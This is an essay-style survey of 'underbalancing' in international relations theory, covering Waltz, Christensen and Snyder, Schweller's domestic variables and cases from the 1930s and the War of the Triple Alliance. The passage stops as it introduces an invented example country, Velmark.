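# Underbalancing: domestic explanations for why states fail to counter rising threats

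## Balance-of-power theory and the puzzle of the 1930s

In international relations, underbalancing is a state's failure to arm or ally enough against a dangerous rising power when its own effort is essential to stopping that power. The political scientist Randall Schweller, in *Unanswered Threats* (2004), applied the term to states that fail to recognise a dangerous threat, choose not to react to it, or react in "paltry and imprudent ways." The idea makes sense only if states are normally expected to do better, an expectation that comes from balance-of-power theory.

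The best-known modern version of balance-of-power theory is Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No government stands above states, a condition called anarchy, so a state under attack cannot count on rescue. Waltz treated each state as a single actor whose only motive is survival. If one state grows strong enough to dominate the rest, the others have good reason to resist while they still can, since a dominant power may later turn on its friends as easily as on its enemies. States that ignore the danger tend to lose territory or independence, and the survivors learn from watching them. The school is called structural realism because its argument depends on how power is distributed among states and not on their constitutions, parties or leaders.

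Waltz meant his theory to explain why similarly placed states behave alike. He thought differences in their behavior came from "differences of internal composition," which would take a theory of foreign policy to explain. So a structural realist can predict that a coalition will sooner or later form against a would-be conqueror, but not which states will join it or when.

A threatened state can balance in two ways. Internal balancing means building up its own military and economic strength through taxes, factories and conscription. This takes years and its citizens pay for it, but the government controls the resulting forces. External balancing means forming or tightening alliances. A treaty can add another country's army almost at once, but the ally may stay out of a war or start one its partner doesn't want. In a world with more than two great powers, states need both methods, as Waltz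 (2000) noted, and uncertainty about the strength of rival coalitions complicates their competition.

States can also respond to a threat without balancing against it. Buck-passing means leaving another state to stop the threat. When German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, told the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, that this was Britain's chance to take the lead. Bandwagoning means aligning with the stronger or more threatening side, as Italy did in June 1940 when it declared war on France after Germany had nearly defeated it. Appeasement means making concessions to satisfy a possible aggressor. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France accepted Germany's annexation of the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia.

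Whether states usually balance or bandwagon matters a good deal for practical policy. According to *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994), small local upsets can cascade through the whole system if states tend to bandwagon. If they tend to balance, local balances regulate themselves, and a prudent power can limit its commitments to places where its core interests are at stake. But a government confident that others will balance has less reason to do so itself.

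### German moves and the responses to them, 1933 to 1939

Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and in October took Germany out of the League of Nations and the Geneva disarmament conference. Germany signed a non-aggression pact with Poland in January 1934. That July, Britain announced an expansion of its air force. In March 1935 Germany revealed that it had an air force and reintroduced conscription, both in breach of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles. Britain, France and Italy condemned these breaches at Stresa in April, and France signed a mutual assistance pact with the Soviet Union in May. In June Britain signed an agreement allowing Germany a navy of up to 35 per cent of British tonnage. On 7 March 1936 German troops marched into the Rhineland, the German territory bordering France that the treaty had demilitarised. Britain and France protested but did not use force. Britain published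 a broader rearmament programme that month, and France adopted one in September.

Germany annexed Austria in March 1938 and met only protests. It then demanded the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia, an ally of France, and at the end of September Britain, France and Italy agreed to the transfer at Munich. On 15 March 1939 German troops occupied Prague. Britain responded on 31 March with a guarantee of Poland, which France joined, and in April it announced conscription. Talks with Moscow over the summer produced no alliance, and on 23 August the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with Germany. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September, and Britain and France declared war two days later.

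### Why the delay is a puzzle

Britain and France had beaten Germany, with allies and after enormous losses, only fifteen years before Hitler took office. They had empires, industry and a treaty that gave them legal grounds to object from the start. In March 1939 the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, called the democracies "unquestionably stronger" than Germany, economically and militarily. Stalin overrated them, but by simple balancing logic two such states should have resisted early, while it was still easy to do so.

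They did roughly the reverse. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder 1990) gives the clearest figures, drawing on the historian Williamson Murray. To overcome Czechoslovakia's thirty-four divisions in September 1938, Hitler would have had to commit the bulk of the German army and air force, leaving eight divisions in the west and giving France an advantage there of seven to one. The Siegfried Line, Germany's western fortification, had 517 bunkers and was 5 per cent complete. France declined to fight then but went to war a year later, when the line had 11,283 bunkers, Germany could spare thirty-five divisions for the west during the Polish campaign, and the Czech army no longer existed. By these counts, waiting had made France's position on land much worse, though France might not have won in 1938, because its army was poor at attacking whatever the odds.

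None of this strictly refutes Waltz. A coalition did form against Germany, and it won. Waltz also described buck-passing as a constant danger when there are several great powers, and cited the 1930s as the example. But he cited 1914 as an example of the opposite danger, in which states bind themselves so tightly to their allies that one reckless partner drags the rest into war. Christensen and Snyder call this "chain-ganging." Germany threatened the same great powers in both periods, and a theory that allows for either mistake cannot predict which one they will make.

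### When states pass the buck

Christensen and Snyder's remedy was to add one variable, namely whether leaders believe that attackers or defenders have the advantage in war. They took it from Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which measures one state takes for its own safety can leave others less safe. If leaders think conquest is quick, they see that an ally may collapse before help arrives, so it is safest to promise full support in advance and fight from the first day. If they think defence is strong, they expect the ally to hold out alone and the aggressor to end up exhausted even if it wins. Waiting then seems low-risk, and may even seem advantageous, since the bystander keeps its army intact.

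Russia provides the clearest comparison. Before 1914 its planners believed that Germany would strike France first, and some wanted to stand aside while the two wore each other down. But they also expected a decision in the west within weeks, and feared that France would be routed and make a separate peace. So Russia invaded East Prussia before it had finished mobilising, and lost an army of a hundred thousand men at Tannenberg. In 1939 Stalin faced a similar position but believed that France could hold out for a long time, so he stayed out of the war. When France fell in 1940, he is said to have asked, "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?" In both years the Russians expected Germany to attack France first, yet they balanced only in 1914. This also counts against the simpler rule that states balance when they expect to be the next victim and pass the buck when they do not.

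Britain's version of the policy was called limited liability. Protected by the English Channel and the French army, Britain planned to contribute only enough to keep France fighting while a blockade wore Germany down. Neville Chamberlain, prime minister from 1937, thought French defences were so strong that Hitler might not attack them. Britain sent only four divisions to France in the autumn of 1939, which shows how little France had gained by then from its own buck-passing.

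The French were trying to shift part of the burden onto Britain. Their chiefs of staff believed that France would lose a long war alone but win a defensive one with Britain fully mobilised. They therefore preferred not to extend the Maginot Line, the fortifications on the German border, along the Belgian frontier, because an open route through Belgium would oblige Britain to help defend it. This reading makes sense of the odd reversal between 1938 and 1939. In 1938 Britain offered no help in a war for Czechoslovakia, but by 1939 it had guaranteed Poland and decided to enlarge its army, and France could expect a substantial British force about six months into a war.

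The beliefs about attack and defence that led to this behaviour were almost exactly wrong both times. Defenders had the advantage in 1914, when most planners trusted in attack. By the late 1930s, conditions favoured the attacker far more than people who remembered the trenches thought.

A second answer relies little on domestic politics. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that British leaders understood the Nazi menace and expected a war. In their account, these leaders believed that the balance had already tipped towards Germany by the Rhineland crisis, that British rearmament would reverse it by the end of the decade, and that concessions would delay war until then. If that is right, some of what looks like failure was deliberate delay. This reading is contested, and Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009) published replies to it within a year in *Debating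 British Decisionmaking toward Nazi Germany in the 1930s*.

### What the structural answers leave open

Christensen and Snyder themselves expose the weak point in the buck-passing argument. During the Munich crisis, the French chief of staff, Maurice Gamelin, told French politicians that an attack on the Siegfried Line would be "a modernized Somme," a long and bloody campaign, but he told Chamberlain that same month that a joint offensive would surely succeed. Christensen and Snyder conclude that in France the wish to pass the buck often drove assessments of defensive strength, rather than the reverse. Similarly, the British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart first decided against sending a large army to the continent and only later worked out why France could hold without one. Christensen and Snyder still insist, reasonably, that governments made strategic calculations and that policy followed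 their logic. But if the conclusion sometimes came before the calculation, something else must explain its appeal, and they grant that domestic pressures influenced the result.

Officials in the same government also disagreed. Robert Vansittart, a senior British diplomat, wrote in early 1938 that British policy assumed that France could hold out without a British expeditionary force and that a war would be long. He predicted that both assumptions would prove false. Vansittart and Chamberlain faced the same distribution of power, so it cannot explain why Chamberlain's estimate became policy instead of Vansittart's.

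Christensen and Snyder set out to explain alliances, and their argument explains much less about how fast a country builds aircraft or trains soldiers. A state that hopes others will face the first attack still gains by arming while it waits, and Ripsman and Levy's version requires it to do so. Explaining the pace of rearmament requires looking at money, labour and consent inside each country.

### Domestic politics between pressure and policy

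In the 1990s, a group of scholars tried to account for conditions inside states without giving up on the balance of power. Rose (1998), in *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy*, reviewed their books together and gave the school its name. They are realists because they hold that a country's relative material power sets the broad limits of its foreign policy. Unlike Waltz's followers, they deny that there is a perfect "transmission belt" from power to policy. They argue that outside pressure works through conditions inside the state to produce policy. Putting outside pressure first also separates them from scholars who start with domestic politics, who have trouble explaining why states with very different systems often act alike in similar situations.

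Rose identified two factors that come between a state's relative power and its foreign policy. The first is perception, since leaders act on the power they think other states have. In Schweller's 1998 study of the Second World War, one of the books Rose reviewed, Stalin mistook France and Britain for a third great centre of power, expected a war of attrition in the west and so "bandwagoned" with Hitler. (Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder give nearly the same account but call it buck-passing, so the two labels overlap more than their definitions suggest.) The second is the strength of the state in relation to its society. Fareed Zakaria asked why the United States, perhaps the richest country in the world by the late nineteenth century, passed up most of its chances to expand abroad. He answered that a small and divided federal government could not raise men or money from the country. Scholars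 call the raising of taxes, loans, labour and soldiers "extraction". In separate work, Christensen found that even leaders who saw a shift in power clearly could struggle to raise the resources for a response. Harry Truman in 1947 and Mao Zedong in 1958 each used conflict with the other's country to win public support for sacrifices they wanted for broader strategic reasons.

Most of the work that Rose surveyed concerned what states do as their own power rises or falls. Schweller applied the same approach to states facing another state's rise, and looked for the causes of a weak response in divisions among leaders, divisions in society and the insecurity of governments. Rose conceded that the approach carries a risk. A scholar who can cite both perceptions and domestic conditions can nearly always explain a gap between power and policy, and Rose allowed that critics might call perception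 "a giant fudge factor." Countries that armed quickly in the 1930s also had quarrelling politicians and reluctant taxpayers, so pointing to such troubles in Britain and France after the fact explains very little unless the theory also specifies which of them slow a state down, and how.

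## What counts as underbalancing

To identify which domestic problems slow a state's response to a threat, we first need a way to tell a slow state from a cautious one. The usual starting point is Schweller's definition, which R. McKay Stangler quotes from the 2006 book version of *Unanswered Threats* in E-International Relations' *Review*. Under this definition, a state underbalances when it faces a dangerous aggressor, the aggressor is "unappeasable" (concessions will not satisfy it), the state's own efforts are "essential to deter or defeat it," and the state either does not balance or balances inefficiently.

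All four conditions must hold, and they concern facts, not what leaders believed. A government can sincerely think a neighbour harmless and still underbalance against it if the neighbour in fact intends conquest. Scholars can therefore apply the term to leaders who meant well, although those leaders would struggle to apply it at the time.

### The four conditions

A state is dangerous when it is both strong and hostile. Britain did not underbalance in Schweller's sense when it let the United States become the dominant naval power in the Americas around 1900, because the Americans had no plan to attack Britain. Schweller sorts rising states by how much they want to change, from limited revisions to the whole international order, and by how willing they are to take risks. The suitable responses range from engagement to aggressive balancing. The danger can also be some years away. Germany could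 not have beaten France in 1934, but states that wait to respond until a rival is strong enough to win usually act too late.

On the account Savic and Shirkey give in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* (2017), a state may be impossible to appease safely even when its present rulers would be content with modest gains. This makes the condition broader than Schweller's word "unappeasable" suggests, since the word sounds like a description of the rulers' character. Savic and Shirkey argue from formal models that all balancing comes from commitment problems, in which a state cannot make a promise that others can rely on. Arms and alliances are expensive, so a rising state and its neighbours would both gain from a deal in which the rising state takes something limited and then stops. But an aggressive state has the same reason to promise restraint as a harmless one, and even a sincere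 government may change its mind later or lose office to a harsher one. They suggest that Southeast Asian states would have little reason to balance against China if it could irrevocably renounce its claims in the South China Sea, but it has no obvious way to do so.

The requirement that a state's effort be essential excludes bystanders whose help would have made no difference. It works well when one state faces one aggressor, but rather badly for a group. Suppose an aggressor has a strength of 10 and each of three threatened states has a strength of 6, so that any two of them can stop it. A state's effort then decides the outcome only when exactly one of the others resists. If all three resist, any one could drop out and the other two would still stop the aggressor. If all three stand aside, none could have stopped it alone, so under a strict reading none of them underbalanced. It seems better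 to call a state's effort essential if a coalition that could plausibly have formed would have needed it.

Whether inaction counts as underbalancing also depends on how strong the rising state is. In *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011), Fiammenghi describes three stages in a state's rise. At first, added power makes the state safer because it deters rivals and attracts allies. Further gains then make it less safe, as allies defect and opponents mobilise. Finally, it becomes so strong that no coalition can defeat it, and other states can only bandwagon. Underbalancing in Schweller's sense belongs mainly to the middle stage, since earlier there is little to balance against and later no effort would be enough. If states delay long enough, their inaction can therefore stop meeting the definition because resistance has become useless. Identifying such cases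 requires looking at the whole period of the rise, not only its end.

A state can underbalance and still win. One of Schweller's cases is the War of the Triple Alliance, which Paraguay fought against Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay from 1864 to 1870. Schweller holds that a divided Brazil and Argentina underbalanced against Paraguay before the war. They won, but their response still counts as underbalancing because firmer preparation might have prevented or shortened the war.

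### Overbalancing and nonbalancing

A state balances appropriately when the danger is real and its arms and alliances are in proportion to it. It overbalances when it mistakes a harmless state for an aggressor. Overbalancing costs money, and a rising power with limited aims may also grow more ambitious if others treat it as an enemy. But if leaders underestimate a state with unlimited aims, it makes further gains, so they have no safe default when they are unsure about a rising state.

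Nonbalancing covers the other choices, such as diplomacy, buck-passing or keeping one's distance. These can be sensible when negotiation can settle the dispute or when another state can handle the aggressor. But whether a policy is harmless nonbalancing or underbalancing can depend on facts its makers do not control. Britain's policy of limited liability rested on the belief that France could hold out with little British help on land. Had that been true, Britain would have avoided raising a large army at no great risk. France fell in six weeks in 1940, and the policy now looks like a failure to give France the help it needed.

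Schweller also allows for a state so strong that the other great powers do not try to balance against it, both because they are too weak and because they see their own well-being as "inextricably tied up" with the leader's. Luke Herrington, in another review for E-International Relations, objects that balance-of-power theory is supposed to explain how states prevent such dominance. He suggests that earlier underbalancing may be one way a single state comes to dominate. This seems right, and it is another reason to look at the whole period of a state's rise.

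### Denmark, Belgium and Britain

Denmark in the 1930s had fewer than four million people and a land border with Germany. When Germany invaded on 9 April 1940, the fighting lasted a few hours. A larger Danish army might have held out for some days, but it would not have deterred Germany or changed the course of the war. Denmark did little to counter a dangerous and unappeasable aggressor, but it did not underbalance, because its effort was not essential to stopping Germany.

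A state does not qualify for this excuse just by being small and neutral, though. Belgium had about eight million people and fielded twenty-two divisions in May 1940. After it returned to neutrality in 1936, it refused to let French and British troops take up positions on its soil before a German attack. A defence of northern France needed Belgian cooperation, so this refusal could count as a failure of external balancing, and therefore as underbalancing, even though Belgium spent seriously on its own army.

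Britain in 1934 is a less clear case. That February, a committee of service chiefs and senior officials advised the cabinet to treat Germany as the "ultimate potential enemy" in long-range planning, so some officials had seen the danger. But Hitler's aims were still in dispute. He publicly demanded equal rights in armaments, as a German leader with quite limited aims might have done, but in February 1933 he had privately told German generals about conquering living space in the east. He had written much the same in *Mein Kampf* in the 1920s, though foreign governments disagreed about how far such an early book would guide his policy in office.

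Given what historians now know, Germany was probably already impossible to appease in 1934, but a minister could reasonably have doubted that on the evidence available at the time. Britain announced an expansion of its air force that July, but the cabinet had cut back the committee's proposals for the army, partly at the Treasury's urging. Whether this counts as inefficient balancing depends on how much a well-governed Britain would have done about a threat that was perhaps five years away.

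By September 1938 nearly everyone in the British government believed Germany was dangerous. British effort was also essential, because France would not fight for Czechoslovakia without it. But British ministers had not read Hitler's directive of May 1938, which declared his unalterable decision to smash Czechoslovakia by force. They saw a demand for a largely German-speaking region, which still fitted the theory that Germany had limited aims. The occupation of Prague six months later contradicted that theory, because almost all the people Germany then annexed were Czechs.

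Schweller counts Britain in these years as a leading case of underbalancing. For 1938, the first three conditions seem to hold, at least in retrospect. The fourth is debatable because Britain was by then rapidly building up its air power. Anyone who claims that Britain balanced inefficiently has to explain what it should have done instead.

### Hindsight and the meaning of "enough"

Stangler's main complaint about the book is that underbalancing is easy to diagnose once everyone knows how events turned out. Schweller grants part of this, writing that without hindsight it is "a very tricky business to infer intentions from behavior," yet also wants the framework to work in real time. Schweller's discussion of Chamberlain shows the difficulty, and Stangler finds it contradictory. Schweller says that Churchill judged Hitler more accurately but that Chamberlain's view was not the product of misperception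 or naivety, then a paragraph later accuses Chamberlain of hubris for claiming to know Hitler's intentions. One could reply that a belief may be reasonable even if the confidence behind it is not, but then the charge against Chamberlain is overconfidence rather than domestic constraint.

Savic and Shirkey describe balancing as a definite cost today to avoid a larger but uncertain cost later, and a little arithmetic based on this shows what hindsight does. Let *c* be the cost of balancing now, *p* the probability that the threat is real, and *L* the loss from meeting a real threat unprepared. Balancing now makes sense if

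*c* < *p* × *L*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that *c* is 10 and *L* is 50. A government that puts *p* at 0.1 expects to lose 5 by waiting, which is less than *c*, so it waits. If it puts *p* at 0.4, it expects to lose 20, which is more than *c*, so it arms. A historian who knows that the threat was real is in effect setting *p* at 1, which makes the expected loss 50 and almost any delay foolish. A fair judgment uses the value of *p* that the evidence supported at the time. For Britain, that value was surely higher after the Rhineland crisis in 1936 than in 1934, and higher again after the annexation of Austria in March 1938, so the charge of underbalancing gets stronger over those years.

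Savic and Shirkey argue that uncertainty about a rising state's capabilities causes potential balancers more trouble than uncertainty about its aims. British ministers in 1938 feared that the German air force could devastate London at the start of a war. German bombers flying from German bases could not have done this, as a German air force study concluded that September. This kind of error makes resistance look more dangerous than it is, and a government can make it even when it knows exactly what the enemy wants.

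Identifying underbalancing requires a standard for how much balancing would have been enough. It is too demanding to require whatever would have deterred or defeated the aggressor, because a state can do everything in its power and still lose. A standard based on what the government could get its parliament, taxpayers and workers to accept is far too lenient. It would also undermine Schweller's theory, which explains underbalancing by divisions among leaders and in society. If those divisions also set the standard for what a state could reasonably do, no divided state would count as underbalancing.

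A usable benchmark lies between these two. It is what a united government could have done with the same economy, geography and information. The domestic obstacles then account for the gap between that policy and the actual one. This fits Schweller's use of structural realism, which he expects to predict well only when a state behaves roughly like a single actor. The benchmark is still hypothetical, and people will disagree about what such a government could have done. For Britain, many readers assume it could have carried out Churchill's proposals for faster rearmament and an alliance with France and the Soviet Union. Peden, in *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement*, rightly treats it as an open question whether those alternatives were practicable. If factories could not have turned out more aircraft in 1936 at any price, or if Moscow would not have fought, then Britain fell less far short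 of the benchmark than Churchill's admirers suppose.

### How often great powers balance

Whether each failure to balance against a dangerous power needs a special explanation depends on how often states balance. If they often fail to, domestic division in Britain or France might be nothing unusual. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) compares coalitions over the last five centuries in the European system and the global maritime system. The leading power in Europe was typically a land power with an army that could seize its neighbours' territory, while the leader of the maritime system was a sea power more interested in markets than in conquering other great powers.

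States often formed coalitions against the leading power in Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power. In the maritime system, greater concentrations of power led to fewer and smaller balancing coalitions, and states allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. The rule that great powers unite against the strongest state therefore holds best when that state has a strong army on the same continent. Nazi Germany was that kind of threat, so the slow response to it is more surprising than, say, the absence of a coalition against Britain in the nineteenth century.

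The record outside modern Europe is worse for balance-of-power theory. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth and eight colleagues presented eight case studies of other international systems, covering more than two thousand years, and found no general tendency towards balance. Their cases include the rise of Rome and Qin's unification of China, where one state conquered its rivals. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon (2009) reviewed four recent books on the subject and similarly concluded that together they give strong grounds for rejecting balance as the normal condition of international politics.

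These findings do not show how often states underbalance, however. A coalition may fail to form because no state was in danger, because the leading state was already too strong, or because states that could have stopped it did not try. Only the last is underbalancing. Levy and Thompson also counted alliances, so a state that armed alone would not appear as a balancer. Nexon adds that realists increasingly disagree about how to define and measure balancing.

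Part of that disagreement is over whether balancing is something states do or something that happens to the system. Fiammenghi gives the example of a state B that grows stronger while A resists and C, D and E do nothing. Many scholars would say that balancing has failed, because most states did not take part. Others would say that it has worked if A alone restores a rough balance. Waltz's 1979 book supports both readings. Underbalancing, however, has to be judged state by state, and whether C, D and E underbalanced by doing nothing depends on how strong A turns out to be. If A succeeds alone, they were free riders whose help A did not need. If A fails and their help would have saved it, they underbalanced.

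### Were Britain and France only waiting?

If Ripsman and Levy are right, Britain's record in 1936 and 1938 may not be underbalancing. Most scholars have treated appeasement as an alternative to balancing. Ripsman and Levy define it more broadly, as a sustained policy of lopsided concessions meant to avoid war at least for a while, and they note that governments may adopt it for different reasons. Some hope to remove the cause of the quarrel. Others want to placate a lesser enemy so they can concentrate on a greater one, which was arguably Britain's purpose when it agreed in April 1938 to recognise Italy's conquest of Ethiopia. Others want time to rearm or find allies against the state they are appeasing. Ripsman and Levy mainly see Britain's policy towards Germany this way, and in such cases concessions are part of balancing.

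*The Preventive War That Never Happened* (2007), an earlier article by the same pair, also covers France, using government papers to argue that French leaders would confront Germany only with British support. Since Britain wanted to wait until it had rearmed, France would have waited too, and a single strategic explanation would cover both countries' inaction.

In the arithmetic above, the argument is that waiting would make *L* smaller. There were grounds for this hope. Hitler also expected time to favour Germany's opponents. In November 1937 he told military chiefs that Germany had to act by 1943 to 1945 at the latest, because its lead in armaments would then shrink as other countries caught up. British air defence improved a great deal in the year after Munich. In September 1938 the Royal Air Force had only a handful of squadrons with modern fighters, and its radar covered little more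 than the approaches to the Thames. A year later it had more than twenty such squadrons, and the radar chain ran along most of the east and south coasts.

On land, however, the extra year favored Germany. It gave Germany time to build the Siegfried Line, and when German forces occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they acquired the Czech army's tanks and the Škoda arms works. Any judgment of a policy of buying time has to consider what both sides did with the time.

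Savic and Shirkey's models give this reading some theoretical support. They imply that states are more likely to delay balancing than to pass the buck, whereas much of the earlier work on the 1930s emphasizes buck-passing. But delay looks the same from outside whether a state is waiting for new aircraft, its leaders cannot agree, or its leaders dread the tax increase.

The strategic account competes with explanations from domestic politics and ideology. If British leaders had good military reasons to wait, then frightened voters, a cautious Treasury and dislike of the Soviet Union may have made waiting more comfortable without causing it. Cabinet papers full of military reasoning support this view, but less decisively than they might appear to, because ministers who wanted to avoid war for domestic reasons also needed military arguments for avoiding it. The French chief of staff's changing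 estimates in September 1938 suggest that such arguments could be tailored to suit a policy.

A government that was really buying time would expect war, arm about as fast as its economy allowed, and look hard for allies. Britain did this only partly. It armed more each year from 1936, but until March 1938 the cabinet kept to the rule that rearmament should not interfere with normal trade, and even after Munich Chamberlain resisted creating a ministry of supply to organise war production. Britain did not seriously seek a Soviet alliance until the spring of 1939. After first meeting Hitler in September 1938, Chamberlain wrote privately that Hitler "could be relied upon when he had given his word." Chamberlain seems to have hoped for a lasting peace while preparing for war in case it failed, though some colleagues were more purely buying time. Ripsman and Levy are probably right that naive hope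 was not the whole of British policy, but it was a larger part than they allow.

Even if the rational-delay argument is right about 1936 and 1938, it starts too late. It takes as given that by the Rhineland crisis British leaders believed the balance had already tipped towards Germany. Rational delay can explain why a country in that position would not fight, but not how Britain came to be in that position three years after Hitler took office, despite having a larger empire, a stronger navy and far better access to raw materials than Germany.

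From 1919 until 1932, British planners assumed that no major war would come for ten years, and the forces and the arms industry shrank accordingly. That was not underbalancing, since Germany was disarmed for most of the period and had no government bent on conquest. But it left few factories able to produce modern weapons in quantity, so rearmament would have been slow under any cabinet. The years from 1934 to early 1938 are different because the government had an official warning about Germany and had begun to rearm, but held the pace below what its own military advisers asked for. If Britain needed time in 1938, it had already let much of it pass, for reasons that had at least as much to do with money, labour and votes as with the military balance.

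## Schweller's theory: four domestic variables and five causal paths

Money, labour and votes all slowed British rearmament. To explain underbalancing more generally, Schweller's *Unanswered Threats* names four domestic variables that affect how strongly a state responds to a threat: elite consensus, elite cohesion, social cohesion, and the vulnerability of the government or regime. Together they measure how far a state departs from the single actor that structural realists assume, and Schweller expects the states that depart furthest to be the most likely to underbalance. The theory applies to small states as well as great powers.

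### The four variables

Elite consensus is agreement among the people who make foreign policy. In a passage that Stangler quotes in E-International Relations, Schweller says leaders must agree that a problem exists, what kind of problem it is, and how to remedy it. A cabinet can agree on the problem but not the remedy, for instance if every minister fears a neighbour but half want an alliance and half want a neutrality treaty. Emirza Adi Syailendra, who applied the theory to Indonesia, also asked whether leaders agreed about the political risks of acting. Sok (2024) reused that list in *The Philippines’ Changing Foreign Policy Strategy toward China and the United States*, a master's thesis at Leiden University. The best evidence comes from cabinet minutes, intelligence estimates and diaries. Speeches are less reliable because ministers often hide their disagreements in public and opposition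 leaders sometimes exaggerate theirs.

Elite cohesion concerns divisions among leaders that persist across issues. Most countries fall somewhere between extreme polarisation and a uniform ideology. The divisions may follow ideology, religion, region, class, ethnicity or the interests of rival ministries. They weaken a state's response because each faction judges a foreign danger partly by whether fighting it would help the faction's rivals at home. Factions may rank threats differently, favour different allies, or want to send troops and money to different places. Signs of low cohesion include party splits, purges, and officials who keep information from ministers they dislike. In the worst case, politicians collaborate with the foreign power to advance themselves at home.

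A country can have consensus without cohesion, or the reverse. Bitter rivals may agree that a neighbour is about to invade, and old allies in a one-party cabinet may disagree about whether it is.

Social cohesion is the degree to which a society's groups accept its institutions and one another. It matters because balancing requires taxes and military service, which people give more readily to a state they regard as their own. Separatist parties, widespread tax evasion, draft-dodging and political strikes suggest that cohesion is low. Before the First World War, for example, Austria-Hungary had enough young men for a larger army. But it kept its annual intake of recruits at the level fixed in 1889 until 1912, largely because Hungarian politicians would not approve more without concessions on the army's language and organisation.

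Government vulnerability is how easily voters, parliament or a revolt could remove a government or bring down the regime. The challengers may be opposition parties, interest groups or the army. Signs include thin majorities, cabinets that fall every few months, mass protests and attempted coups. It is the only one of the four variables for which a high value makes balancing harder. A government close to losing office will hesitate to raise taxes, and a regime that fears its own people may not want to arm them. Germany's war minister, Josias von Heeringen, resisted the general staff's demand for three new army corps in 1913 partly because the new corps would have needed officers from outside the social circles that the army trusted. Germany had the men and could have found the money, but a larger army seemed to threaten the social order it was supposed to protect.

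### Willingness and ability

In Schweller's theory, elite consensus and elite cohesion mainly affect whether a state is willing to balance, while the other two variables, social cohesion and government vulnerability, mainly affect whether it can extract the resources to do so.

Balance-of-power theory tends to take for granted that states can extract resources from their societies, a gap Luke Herrington stresses in his review of Schweller's book. The usual measures of national power count people, factories and raw materials, but a state can use only what its officials manage to tax, buy or conscript. Suppose two countries each have a national income of 100. If one can raise 12 for defence before its taxpayers or parliament revolt, and the other can raise only 4, the first has three times as much to spend on arms. So in Schweller's theory, political institutions and the quality of administration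 count as part of a country's power.

A state needs both the willingness and the ability to counter a threat, and more of one does not make up for a lack of the other. If its leaders are united but cannot raise taxes, it will build few aircraft. A foreign loan might solve that problem, but it would do almost nothing for a state that has a rich treasury and leaders who cannot agree on how to use it.

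Schweller acknowledges with the word "primarily" that the division between willingness and capacity is not strict. A prime minister with a majority of two may be able to introduce a tax bill but unwilling to risk office over it. Vulnerability then affects the will to act rather than the state's capacity. Divided elites can also reduce capacity, for instance if a hostile faction controls the committee that approves the budget.

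Indonesia's response to China gives some support to the willingness half of the theory. Sebastian and Syailendra (2018), drawing on the views of high-ranking officials, found that Indonesian leaders disagreed about whether China was a threat. They argue that this lack of consensus discouraged more aggressive balancing and that their findings largely support Schweller. But they call it a "further brake", which implies there were others. Indonesia is much weaker than China and trades heavily with it, so a united leadership might also have been cautious. The evidence shows that disagreement discouraged balancing, as Schweller expects, but not how much more Indonesia would have done without it.

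### From threat to policy

Schweller's book also puts the variables in order. As Sok draws the general model, it runs:

rise of an external threat → social cohesion, elite cohesion and government vulnerability → elite consensus on strategy → balancing or not balancing.

Here elite consensus comes last, and the other three variables help produce it rather than acting alongside it as parallel causes. Leaders who see a foreign danger consider whether the public will pay for a response, whether rival factions will exploit the issue, and whether the government will survive. They then agree on a costly response, agree on a cheap one, or fail to agree. If this sequence is right, domestic weakness can prevent a costly response before a government proposes any tax, because ministers who expect to lose the vote may never ask for the money.

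Drawn this way, the chain leaves out cases in which leaders agree to arm but try and fail to raise the money. In such cases, ability limits the result directly, without first changing leaders' minds. Schweller accepts that agreement among leaders is not enough for proper balancing, so a fuller diagram would need a second arrow from social cohesion and government vulnerability straight to policy.

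Schweller allows that some of the domestic conditions will be missing in some cases, so his theory includes five causal schemes that lead to underbalancing. He tests them on Britain and France between the wars, France from 1877 to 1913, and the War of the Triple Alliance. Neither Herrington nor Stangler lists all five, but Stangler describes the third, in which social fragmentation and regime vulnerability combine in a state that may be at risk of breaking apart. Such a state underbalances because it can barely hold itself together, let alone organise against a neighbour.

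Schweller applies this scheme to Brazil and Argentina, and Argentina shows its logic more clearly. From 1852 to 1861 the province of Buenos Aires and the other provinces had separate governments. They had only just reunited when Paraguay, a much smaller but far more cohesive country, went to war with Brazil in 1864. Paraguay's ruler, Francisco Solano López, still thought of Argentina as the divided country of the 1850s. In 1865 he invaded it, and Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay signed the alliance that eventually destroyed him. The government in Buenos Aires was more united than López thought, but the country was still partly divided. That July, thousands of cavalrymen from the province of Entre Ríos deserted at Basualdo instead of marching against Paraguay. The invasion had given Argentine leaders a reason to act together, but they still struggled to raise troops from a reluctant province.

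This is reasonable evidence that fragmentation hindered Argentina, but weaker evidence for the scheme as a whole, because Argentina changed course so quickly once Paraguay attacked. Its leaders may not have expected an attack. Stangler thinks the scheme fits the war imperfectly and calls this chapter the weakest in the book. Herrington would have preferred more on how Brazil and Argentina responded and less on Paraguay, which was expanding rather than balancing.

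Schweller also illustrates the schemes with Germany under Wilhelm II and with the Soviet Union on the eve of the German invasion in June 1941. On the Soviet case, he argues that leaders who badly want to avoid war tend to read the evidence in ways that make war look unlikely. Joseph Stalin received many warnings of the attack and dismissed them. The Soviet government could certainly extract resources, having forced its population through more than a decade of crash industrialisation and built an enormous army. No faction could challenge Stalin openly after the purges of 1937 and 1938. By most outward signs the leadership was united, but it wrongly judged an attack unlikely.

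The Soviet case shows that consensus helps a state balance only if leaders agree that there is a threat and that they should resist it. Leaders can also agree to wait or to make concessions, so the content of their agreement matters as much as its extent. It is also hard to treat a dictator's private misreading of the evidence as a domestic constraint comparable to a hostile parliament.

### An invented democracy

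Velmark, an imaginary parliamentary democracy of twenty million people, illustrates how the theory works. A larger neighbour has doubled its army in four years and seized a port from a third country. Velmark's chiefs of staff ask the government to raise defence spending from 2 to 4 per cent of national income, introduce conscription and sign an alliance with a friendly power. An observer might code the country as follows.

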